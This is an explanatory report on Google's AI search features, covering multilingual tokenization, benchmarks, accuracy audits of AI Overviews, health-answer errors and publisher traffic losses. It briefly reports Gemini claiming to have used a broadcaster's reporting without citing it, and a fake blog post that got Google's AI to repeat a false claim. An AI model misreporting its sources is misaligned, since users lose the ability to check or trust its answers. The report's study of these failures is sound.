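A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed number of places, so giving more to one language leaves fewer for others. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tested redistributing them in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*. They tripled the training text for each of the 44 languages in which their tokenizer still needed more tokens than OpenAI's. With the vocabulary size unchanged, their tokenizer then needed fewer tokens than OpenAI's in 33 more languages, but it lost its lead in eight others, including Greek, Korean and Polish. It also did slightly worse in English and the languages of India. Another version, with a vocabulary 2.6 times as large (about 524,000 tokens), needed fewer tokens than OpenAI's in 203 of 204 languages, but a larger vocabulary makes the model larger.

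A tokenizer for a single language avoids this competition. For Sindhi, one of the February additions, *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) reports about 1.2 tokens per word, while Gemma 3 needs about 2.3. A tokenizer in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a model trained only for Turkish, needs 1.53 to 1.57 tokens per word. Even a multilingual tokenizer with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens needed 41% more tokens than a Turkish one, according to *TabiBERT* (2025).

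Where a tokenizer cuts words may matter as well as how many cuts it makes. *TokSuite* (2025) shows how different tokenizers handle *gün sayısı* ("number of days"). The second word consists of *sayı* ("number") and *-sı* ("its"), but GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts it into two other Turkish words, *say* ("count") and *ısı* ("heat"). In *Morpheus* (2026), only 32–33% of the distinct tokens from ordinary tokenizers matched Turkish word parts, compared with 57.1% for a tokenizer designed around word structure, but that tokenizer produced about 30% more tokens for the same text.

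It is unclear how much a model's answers improve when its tokenizer splits words better. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) found that people used common sense to interpret ambiguous Turkish sentences and language models did not, and it suggests broken-up suffixes as one possible cause. But it also cites earlier work in which splitting words between their meaningful parts did not automatically produce a better model. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) adds that a very low number of tokens per word can mean the tokenizer keeps whole words as single tokens, which may hide how their endings work.

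### Languages with few pages

Ministries, newspapers, universities, shops and forums publish many web pages in Turkish, so for most questions the hard part is choosing between pages. Wolof, Quechua and Romansh are low-resource languages, meaning there is little digital text to train a model on or to retrieve when answering a question.

Most people in Senegal speak Wolof, but the government and most newspapers write in French. Quechua is a group of varieties spoken in several Andean countries. Google lists it as a single language, though speakers of one variety can find another hard to understand. Romansh has far fewer speakers than either Wolof or Quechua, but it has a public broadcaster and the Swiss authorities publish in it. A search in Romansh about a Swiss referendum might therefore turn up better pages than a search in Wolof about a Senegalese election.

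If AI Mode finds no good page in the user's language, it can show whatever links it has, answer from what the model learned in training, or search in another language. Cross-language retrieval works either by translating the query or by using embeddings from a multilingual model, which place a Wolof question near a French passage with the same meaning. Google has not said when AI Mode searches in another language, but it probably does so at least sometimes, since Reid told NDTV that the technology lets people access information across languages.

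If someone in Dakar asks in Wolof how to register a birth, the best page is probably an official Senegalese one in French, and a correct Wolof summary of it would be very useful. But France has a different procedure and many more pages about it than Senegal has about its own. Reid said the ranking considers which content may be more useful for the user's location, which should help. If it fails, the user gets France's rules in good Wolof, and someone who can't read French can't catch the mistake by checking the linked page. Romansh speakers are better off because nearly all of them also read German.

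Machine-translated and machine-written pages are another risk, especially in languages with few real pages. A site owner can now have a model produce hundreds of pages in Wolof at almost no cost. In a hypothetical example, 500 such pages would make up 1% of the total if a subject already had 50,000 pages in Turkish, but 83% if it had only 100 in Wolof. It is unknown how often AI Mode uses such pages in the new languages.

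*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge by more than 350 researchers, provides some evidence of how good the translations would be. It used Gemini models to translate questions from English into 131 language varieties, and native speakers then corrected the translations. The speakers changed an average of 25 characters per question, or about 13% of the text. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that AI Mode does not support, they changed an average of 274 characters. Translated pages would probably be usable in most languages, with some mistakes, but would need rewriting in a few.

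Models also struggled to write original questions about local life. The Azerbaijani contributors to *Global PIQA* reported that the models "produced poor quality samples", none of which the contributors used. A good test question is harder to write than an ordinary web page, so this doesn't show that all machine-written Azerbaijani is bad. But if AI Mode retrieves a page that an older model wrote, it may repeat any mistakes in it and link to the page as support. Developers may later collect the same page as training text.

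### Safety filters in other languages

Safety filters have to recognise threats, hate speech, dangerous medical advice and signs that a user may be suicidal. A filter trained mostly on English can miss a slur in another language, or block a harmless question because one word resembles something offensive. In Turkish, the dotless *i* can cause this second error. *Sıkıldım* means "I got bored", but with dotted letters it becomes an obscenity, so a filter that treats the two letters as the same would flag a harmless message about boredom.

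Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro includes one multilingual safety result, a change of +0.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it marks as "non-egregious". The change on its general text test was −10.4%. If a minus sign means fewer violations, as the card's notes suggest, the improvement on the general test did not extend to the multilingual one. Google doesn't name the languages it tested. It tested the model without any filters that Search adds, and Turkish users got a different Gemini 3 model at launch.

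### Multilingual and Turkish benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. *Global PIQA* is especially useful here because one part tests how well a model answers the same questions in different languages, and the other uses questions that native speakers wrote about local life, such as food, customs and household objects. The Turkish tests in the table come from *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026).

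| Test | Questions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Global PIQA*, translated part | 103 in each of 131 language varieties, four options | Best proprietary model: 68 points between its best and worst languages; best score by any model in Ekpeye: 33%; Gemma 4 31B: 82.4% on average |
| *Global PIQA*, local part | 100 in each of 136 language varieties, two options | Gemma 4 31B: 84.9% on average |
| TR-MMLU, questions shared with Turkish MMLU Pro | 981 in Turkish, five options | GPT-6 Astra: 93.7% |
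| Turkish MMLU Pro | 12,000 in Turkish, ten options | GPT-6 Astra: 81.4%; Gemma 4 31B: 63.6% |

The best models now do well in most of the languages in *Global PIQA*. At least one model reached 90% in all but six languages in the translated part and all but 12 in the local part. AI Mode supports none of the languages in which every model scored below 80% on either part, such as Ekpeye, Idoma and Sundanese. Google seems to have stopped short of the languages that models handle worst. The Gemini models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the Gemini 4 Hydrogen model that AI Mode now uses.

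Smaller models have more trouble. Gemma 4 31B, the best downloadable model in the test, averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. AI Mode usually runs on fast models rather than the largest ones. Gemini's Flash models are probably stronger than Gemma, but they may lose more accuracy in Hausa or Wolof than the largest models do.

Results on the local questions support Google's point about translation. In Lingala, the best score fell from 92% on the translated questions to 72% on the local ones, and in Plateau Malagasy it fell from 95% to 76%, even though guessing would get half of the local questions right and only a quarter of the translated ones. The models evidently handled these languages much better than facts about the places. However, the local questions vary in difficulty between languages, and with only 100 questions,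 chance alone can move a score by about six percentage points in either direction at a true accuracy of 90%.

Many older Turkish tests were of limited use because they were machine-translated from English. A translated question about an American school or holiday can be grammatical without testing any knowledge of Turkey. To address this, *Cetvel* (2025) includes material on Turkish language and culture among its 23 tasks, some of which require the model to write text. TR-MMLU has 6,200 multiple-choice questions in 62 subject areas, including law and healthcare.

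Bayram made the Turkish questions harder by adding five answers to each from other questions on the same subject, for a total of ten options. On the 981 questions that appeared in both versions, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 93.7% to 83.1%, though its knowledge of Turkish and the subjects had not changed. In 102 of the 115 cases where it switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it chose one of the added answers, some of which may also have been correct. The drop was 24.4 points on questions flagged as asking for an exception, such as "which of these is not …?", and 5.9 points on the rest. Bayram therefore advises against using the ten-option scores to rank models. The study did not test Gemini, and it ran Gemma in compressed form on a desktop computer, so its results are weak evidence about the model behind AI Mode.

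### Multiple-choice scores and search answers

A high multiple-choice score shows that a model can read the language and pick the right answer from a list. A good search answer requires that ability, but AI Mode isn't given a list. For the honeymoon question, it has to find the relevant facts itself and write a clear answer in Turkish with links that support it. A model could answer every benchmark question about visa-free travel correctly and still rely on an outdated page when searching.

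The score can also underestimate the product, because most benchmarks test what the model learned in training, while AI Mode can look things up. A model trained on little text about Kyrgyz tax law could still answer correctly if it finds the right page and interprets it properly. Retrieval should fill many of the model's gaps in a language with a large web, such as Turkish. It will help less in Wolof, where both the model and the search index have little text to draw on. Audits of live products can measure the model and search together, but someone has to carry them out in each language.

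Tests of AI agents, which complete tasks in several steps, come closer to what AI Mode does. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Kimi 2.6, a downloadable model from China, scored higher in English than in Spanish, German, French or Italian on most measures. All four languages have a great deal of text online, so the gap could well be larger for the languages Google added in February.

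## How often the answers are wrong

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI Mode, or for AI Overviews in Turkish. The best evidence comes from three audits of AI Overviews in English. About 9% of answers to short factual questions were wrong in February 2026. All three audits also found that the linked pages often don't support the answers.

Three measures are easy to confuse: whether an answer is true, whether the linked pages support it, and whether those pages are reliable. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives an example that involves all three. An AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Google linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia article. Only the Wikipedia article supported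 the answer, and it contradicted itself by giving both 1986 and 1987.

### How the three audits worked

The New York Times commissioned its test from the AI startup Oumi, which used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches from Google's Trends page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, for which doctors wrote the marking criteria.

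| Audit | Questions | Date | Judge | Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, for The New York Times | 4,326 SimpleQA searches, run twice | October 2025 and February 2026 | Oumi's own AI system | Gemini 2, then Gemini 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US searches, which produced 7,583 Overviews | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast, with samples checked by hand | Probably Gemini 3, judging by the date |
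| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, which produced 3,481 Overviews | 16 to 18 September 2026 | Oumi's HallOumi model for the links, GPT-4.1 for the doctors' criteria | Unclear |

### Whether the answer is true

Oumi found that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February. With more than 4,000 questions, a six-point gain is too large to be due to chance. The percentages themselves are less certain than the gain because an AI system marked the answers. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the correct answers, those would make up about a fifth of the errors it counted in February.

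Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", and the company objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Such errors would make AI Overviews look less accurate than they are, but they would have affected both rounds, so they don't undermine the improvement between them.

Adriance also said, correctly, that the questions don't reflect what people search for, but it is unclear which way this biases the result. OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that were hard for its own models, and many real searches are easier. But every SimpleQA question has one short answer, so the test can't measure how Google handles a request like the honeymoon question, where the system has to guess the traveller's passport and combine several facts.

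In Google's own test of Gemini 3 without the search engine, 28% of the model's information was incorrect, according to the Miami Herald. If the two tests are comparable, searching removes about two-thirds of the errors. Google can still give a wrong answer when it finds the right page. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

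The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Oumi didn't measure how well people would have done with ordinary search results. Web pages contain mistakes too, and readers misread pages that are correct. A 9% error rate could therefore be better or worse than the rate before AI Overviews.

### Whether the linked pages support it

Accuracy improved between October and February, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported in October, compared with only 40% in February. A user who checked the links could therefore have confirmed fewer answers after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

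Xu and colleagues arrived at a figure that looks far better. They split the Overviews into 98,020 single facts and compared each with the full text of the linked pages. Only 11.0% lacked support:

- For 7.0%, none of the linked pages mentioned the fact. One Overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that didn't appear in any of its sources.
- For 2.7%, a linked page contradicted it. One Overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.
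- For 1.4%, the linked pages disagreed with each other.

Most of the gap between 11% and 56% comes from what each team counted. Oumi counted whole answers, while Xu's team counted individual facts, of which an Overview contains about 13. Xu's team found at least one unsupported fact in 58% of Overviews, which is close to Oumi's 56%. If every Overview had 13 facts and the unsupported ones were spread at random, 78% of Overviews would have had at least one. The unsupported facts are therefore concentrated in some Overviews. In 2.7% of Overviews, more than half the facts lacked support.

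The 11% figure is probably too high. The researchers didn't read linked pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, so a fact that appeared only there counted as unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful fact in the Overviews that linked to them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also a problem because the pages had often changed by the time the crawler saved them.

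Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health. After correcting for the strictness of their checking software, they estimated that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had links, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. In one Overview, a parent whose child had bumped their head got advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the linked pages. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no link.

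For health searches, Xu's team had found support for about 95% of facts, though from only 74 Overviews. The tests differ in several ways. Trending searches are mostly a few words long, while the HealthBench questions had a median of 31 words. Judging by the length of the Overviews, Agnoli's statements averaged about 40 words, so one statement could contain several facts and fail because of one of them. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if both teams used the same questions and checker.

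Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate" in the way other language models might, because they draw on top web results. It does not appear to have replied publicly to either academic audit. Its complaint about unrealistic questions hardly applies to Xu's audit, which used searches that Google itself listed as popular. It applies more to Agnoli's, since few people type 31 words into a search box, but Agnoli's team repeated the analysis on shorter questions and reached the same main conclusions.

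In the health audit, links were a poor guide to whether an Overview was right, even when the linked pages supported its statements. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better on the doctors' criteria than those with poorly supported ones, and Overviews without any links scored about the same as the rest. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer largely from what it learned in training, or that the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Either would fit Google's statement that its models look for more supporting pages while they generate a response.

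### Whether the sources are reliable

The audits' findings on the quality of the linked pages seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues scored pages from 0 to 1 using a combination of expert and public ratings of news sites. Pages linked from AI Overviews averaged 0.73, and all the results on the first page averaged 0.61. Half the ordinary results came from social media and other sites where anyone can post, compared with 14% of the AI links. Agnoli and colleagues found that the AI links scored slightly worse than ordinary results on four of six criteria for health pages, such as whether they came from a qualified author or institution. The Overviews linked more often to commercial publishers like WebMD and less often to hospitals and public health services.

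Much of the disagreement disappears when both comparisons are limited to the top results. Agnoli's team looked only at the top five ordinary results. In Xu's data, the top three were also a little more credible than the AI links, and the top five were about equal to them. AI Overviews therefore offer more credible sources than the whole page of results, but not more credible ones than the first result or two, which are all that many people open.

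An answer can also accurately repeat a page that is false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first among technology journalists. The Miami Herald reported that Google repeated his victory as fact a day later. That answer would have passed a test of whether the cited page supports it. Google replied that its ranking protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't make. Ordinary users have no reason to search for hot-dog-eating journalists, but the same method could work for an obscure clinic or travel agency, where few other pages would contradict the false one.

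Organised propaganda is harder to test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well. NPR was more cautious about the AI summaries in search engines, whose results varied by product.

### Health answers and the Guardian's investigation

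In January 2026, the Guardian found that some AI Overviews gave health information that could harm people. One of its main examples was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to Storyboard18, the Overview listed numbers without allowing for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A seriously ill person could compare their result with the list and decide they were well. *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) also describes an Overview that wrongly advised patients with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which they often need to keep up their weight.

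Checking facts one at a time can miss misleading omissions. Even if every number in the liver answer matched a laboratory's page, the answer would still mislead because of what it left out.

Google removed AI Overviews for that search and for a similar one about liver function tests. A few days later, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced one. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or break its policies. Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026) reported that the company continued to call the feature "helpful" and "reliable". Slightly reworded versions of the same searches could still bring up an Overview.

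The removals were evidently narrow. Eight months later, Agnoli and colleagues got an Overview for 96.4% of their health questions. GPT-4.1 marked these against the doctors' criteria, and it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. The results were mixed:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Overviews that passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% of 861 |
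| Overviews that referred an emergency to care with the right urgency | 94.9% of 413 |
| Overviews that contained a wrong or harmful claim the doctors had warned against | 22.2% of 2,065 |

Overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy. Omissions accounted for 89% of the points they lost and false statements for only 11%, so the score does not mean that 46% of the information was false. The criteria also favour longer answers than Google usually gives, which helps to explain the low completeness score.

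The last row is the most worrying. In one case, the mistake doctors had warned against was advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% applies only to questions where doctors had named a specific mistake in advance, so it isn't the rate for all health searches. Among these questions, 28% of the Overviews that passed the general check still contained a named mistake, so the check misses a lot.

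*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of the AI Overviews contained medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor. The share was 7% for featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a passage from a single site in a box.

### AI Mode and other languages

The error rate of AI Mode could be higher or lower than that of AI Overviews, since the two may use different models. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested both features between May and July 2026 using accounts set up for children. It assessed whether Google's protections work for young users rather than how often the answers are wrong.

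There also appears to be no accuracy audit of either feature in Turkish or in any language that Google added in February. The nearest substitute is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and 271 journalists judged the answers.

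These were chat assistants. The organisers considered AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't show one for current news, and AI Mode was not yet available outside the United States. The Gemini app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now several versions old.

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Gemini did worst, at 76%, almost entirely because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems. It did best on factual accuracy, excluding quotations. By the report's raw counts, 14% of Gemini's answers had significant factual errors, compared with 16% to 20% for the other three.

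The sourcing figure is probably a poor guide to AI Mode. The journalists began each question by asking Gemini to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, and it often claimed to have done so without linking to that reporting. It gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its answers. AI Mode is designed to attach links, although the audits of AI Overviews show that a link may not support the sentence beside it.

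No Turkish broadcaster took part. Georgian was the only one of the study's 14 languages that Google added to AI Mode in February 2026. The Georgian broadcaster, GPB, complained that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when its journalists asked for Georgian sources. Assistants included direct links more reliably in English than in the other languages.

The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% for one broadcaster to 40% for another. Each broadcaster judged about 120 answers, so chance can move a rate of 20% by about seven points either way, too little to explain the whole range. Some of the variation may come from how strictly journalists judged the answers or how many good pages were available in each language. The organisers warned that they hadn't designed the study to compare languages, so its results can't be used to estimate a rate for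 Georgian, let alone Turkish.

The results also go out of date quickly. On the BBC's questions, the share of Gemini answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% in the six months between the BBC's first test and this one. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

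### What an error rate means at Google's scale

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. Several news outlets multiplied this by Oumi's error rate and got very different results. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimated up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour.

The calculation is:

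wrong answers = searches × share of searches that show an AI Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong

TechSpot's number is 10% of all searches, so it assumes that every search produces an Overview. Chandler's fits an error rate of 9% if half of them do. Xu's team measured the share at 13.7%, which gives a much lower total:

| Share of searches with an Overview | Share of Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers an hour |
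|---|---|---|
| 100% (implied by TechSpot) | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% (implied by Chandler) | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% (measured by Xu and colleagues) | 9% | 7 million |

Even the 13.7% figure depends on which searches were tested. Just over half of Xu's searches were about sport, where Overviews are fairly rare. Searches phrased as questions produced an Overview 65% of the time, and Agnoli's health questions nearly always did.

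The error rate is just as uncertain, because it comes from SimpleQA. If nine in ten real Overviews answered easy questions and were wrong 1% of the time, while the rest answered questions as hard as SimpleQA's and were wrong 9% of the time, the overall rate would be 1.8%, and the bottom row of the table would fall from 7 million to 1.4 million. These shares are invented, but they show that a plausible change in the mix of questions can alter the total fivefold. The total also counts a wrong date for a museum and a dangerous dose as one error each, and it includes answers that nobody read.

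The formula can't be applied to Turkey yet, because Google has not published how many searches people make there or how many show an *AI Bakışı* summary, and nobody has measured how often the Turkish answers are wrong. Using the English 9% would assume that Google finds equally good pages in Turkish and that Gemini reads them equally well. The best models do well on Turkish exam questions, but those tests don't involve searching. An audit could start with a few hundred common Turkish searches, including some about visa rules and medical questions, and have Turkish speakers check the answers and the links.

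## What AI answers do to website visits and advertising

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) estimated, from a randomised experiment in the United States, that people click through to websites about 40% less often when an AI Overview appears. A second experiment found a similar effect. Publishers report falls of between 10% and 89%, but their figures measure different things, and Overviews are only one of the causes. There appears to be no published measurement for Turkey.

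### The exchange behind free search

Websites let Google copy their pages into its index without charge because Google sends them visitors. The visitors see advertisements, and some subscribe or start coming to the site directly. In an article about their experiment on the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen add that visits show publishers what their audience wants.

Google's AI answers depend on web pages but give users less reason to open them. Weather boxes and featured snippets already had this effect, though mostly for simple questions. A generated answer can combine information from several pages and replace a visit to each of them.

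A site's loss depends on how often Overviews appear and how much they reduce clicks. As an example with invented figures, suppose a Turkish news site's links appear in Google's results 20 million times a month, users click 5% of the time, and the site earns 100 lira in advertising per thousand visits. Overviews then start to appear on 40% of these searches, and the click rate on those searches falls to 3%.

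| | Before | After, searches without an Overview | After, searches with an Overview | After, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search views a month | 20 million | 12 million | 8 million | 20 million |
| Click-through rate | 5% | 5% | 3% | 4.2% |
| Visits | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 240,000 | 840,000 |
| Advertising income | 100,000 lira | 60,000 lira | 24,000 lira | 84,000 lira |

The click-through rate falls by 40% where an Overview appears, but the site's total visits and income fall by only 16%. That can still ruin the site. If it spends 90,000 lira a month and has no other income, a monthly profit of 10,000 lira becomes a loss of 6,000.

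### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the Overviews, so the groups should be alike in other ways. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January or February 2026. The extension left the results unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

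Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The table compares the first two groups.

| Searches | Measure | Overviews left in place | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | Clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| | Searches without a click to a website | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no Overview | Clicks to websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | Searches without a click to a website | 50% | 47% |
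| All searches | Clicks to websites per search | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| | Searches without a click to a website | 60% | 50% |

The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 is 38%, the figure given in the paper's first version. PPC Land reported that a June revision put it at 39.8%. The 0.38 includes clicks on links inside the Overview, so those links do not make up for the loss. Where Google produced no Overview, the extension had nothing to remove and the two groups behaved almost alike. This is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference elsewhere.

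Overviews reduced clicks per search by 19% across all searches. This is the better figure for estimating how many clicks a typical site loses in total, although a site that mainly answers factual questions could lose much more.

Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. The first ordinary result below a top Overview received about half as many clicks as it did without one. Overviews further down made no difference. However, Google chooses the position, so the searches with a lower Overview may have been different kinds of searches. Moving every Overview down the page might therefore not restore all the clicks.

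The effect was also nearly twice as large among people who had said they were comfortable using AI tools. If more people become comfortable with them, websites could lose more clicks even if Google doesn't show Overviews more often.

Participants did not seem to miss the Overviews. Both groups gave Google an average of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, and over 95% either noticed no change or were unsure. This weakens the argument that publishers' losses are a necessary trade-off for a better search engine. But a general question about the past two weeks could easily fail to detect a benefit such as saving ten seconds on some searches.

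The experiment covered only desktop computers. On a phone, an Overview fills more of the screen, so the effect could well be larger there.

Results for the AI Mode group are weaker evidence because many of its members dropped out or installed software to get around the restriction. Those who stayed clicked on 0.36 websites per search, compared with 0.52 in the group with ordinary results. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which should have raised the AI Mode figure.

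Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published a second randomised experiment, with 1,100 participants, on 18 August 2026. Removing both AI features increased the share of searches that led to a website by 8.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research*. This is close to the 10-point increase that Agarwal and Sen found when they removed Overviews.

Wang's team found a larger effect for AI Mode. When it was the only option, click-through fell by 18.8 points, and clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia all declined. People trusted the results less, and the share who used a rival search engine rose by 11.2 points. But these participants could not choose when to use AI Mode. People who choose it probably have questions that suit it, so they are likely to be more satisfied and might not have clicked on many links anyway.

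### Wikipedia as a natural experiment

Because the researchers could not control who saw AI Overviews, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, which Google's American launch of Overviews had presumably not affected. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reported that Overviews reduced visits from search engines by about 5%. Google disputes how the researchers counted these visits.

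This result is compatible with the much larger effect in the experiments, because the 5% is an average over all searches that could lead to Wikipedia, including those without an Overview and those on other search engines. If an Overview removes 38% of clicks, a 5% overall fall would mean Overviews appeared on about one in eight of these searches.

The method works only if nothing else changed the popularity of English articles relative to the others. Wikipedia is also unusual because Google's summaries link to it so often. The paper cites other research that found increased engagement on Reddit, so the effect varies between sites.

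### The Pew study and newer browsing data

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation that recorded the web browsing of 900 people in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses their 68,879 Google searches. Users clicked on a result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the Overview about 1% of the time, and they were more likely to stop browsing after seeing one.

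The paper makes no causal claim, because Google decides which searches get an Overview. Someone who types their bank's name wants to visit its site and doesn't need a summary, while someone who asks when Valentine's Day is may not need a website. Users would therefore click on results less often in searches with Overviews even if the Overviews had no effect. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, likewise notes that searches without an Overview tend to come from people who are going to click.

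Agarwal and Sen's data can be used to check how much this matters. In the group that saw ordinary results, people clicked 40% less on searches with an Overview than on searches without one. The Overviews themselves reduced clicks by 38%, so a simple comparison would have been almost right. It may have been less accurate for Pew's data, because Overviews appeared on only 18% of searches in March 2025, and Google may have chosen those searches more narrowly.

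Overviews have since become more common. *Google Yapay Zekâ Özeti arama alışkanlıklarını değiştiriyor* (Sinan Küstür, 2026) reports an estimate by the web analytics company Similarweb that the share of searches showing an Overview rose from 15% to 43% in a year, close to the 42% in the experiment. If each Overview removes 38% of clicks, and all searches would otherwise get the same number of clicks, an increase from 18% to 42% of searches would raise the overall loss of clicks from about 7% to about 16%.

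The research company SparkToro found that 68% of American Google searches between January and April 2026 ended without a click to a website outside Google. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* reported that the same study found AI Overviews on more than 20% of searches, and that click-through was nearly 60% lower on those searches. This is another simple comparison, so it may exaggerate the effect of Overviews. SparkToro warned against comparing the 68% with its older figures because the data and methods differed.

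Only 0.34% of the searches in SparkToro's data moved into AI Mode, so even if AI Mode removed every click from those searches, it could hardly have affected total traffic in early 2026. If use of AI Mode kept doubling every quarter, the rate Google had reported, that share would reach 2.7% by the end of the year.

Some data suggest that the decline has slowed. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 5.47 million search queries for 53 brands and found that click-through was levelling off in early 2026. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, cited figures from the software company Semrush showing that, for search terms that bring up an Overview, the share of searches without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. Users may have learned to look beyond the summary, or Google may have begun to show Overviews on searches where people click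 more anyway.

*846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (Van Buskirk, 2026) found that users scroll back up the results page nearly twice as often when it has an AI Overview. Perhaps they look at the other results and then return to the summary.

### Publishers' own figures

Publishers can measure how many visitors they have lost, but they can't easily tell why. The figures in the table come from several reports. Xu and colleagues cite the survey by Digital Content Next, an American trade body. Digiday reported the figures from Britain's Professional Publishers Association. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* summarises data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, covers DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail. UCLA Anderson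 Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* covers Business Insider.

| Who reported it | What fell | Size of the fall | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Next | Visits from Google Search, median publisher | 10% | Eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier |
| Professional Publishers Association | Click-through rate at many brands with stable rankings | 10–25% | Year on year, reported in 2025 |
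| Chartbeat | Visits from Google Search | 34% overall; 22% for large publishers, 60% for small ones | 2024 to 2025 |
| Business Insider | Visits from ordinary search results | 55% | April 2022 to April 2025 |
| DMG Media | Click-through rate | Up to 89% | 2025 |

The 89% figure is DMG Media's worst case, and it measures a fall in click-through rate, not total visits. The company gave the figure to Britain's competition regulator, so it had an interest in presenting the damage as serious. Business Insider's decline is also large, but AI Overviews can't explain all of it because the period begins two years before Google launched them.

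Chartbeat's figures are more useful because they cover many sites. The percentage drop in search visits was nearly three times as large for small publishers as for large ones, probably because many people search for a large newspaper by name and click on it regardless of what else is on the page. Total traffic to publishers fell by only 6%, because much of it comes from sources other than search.

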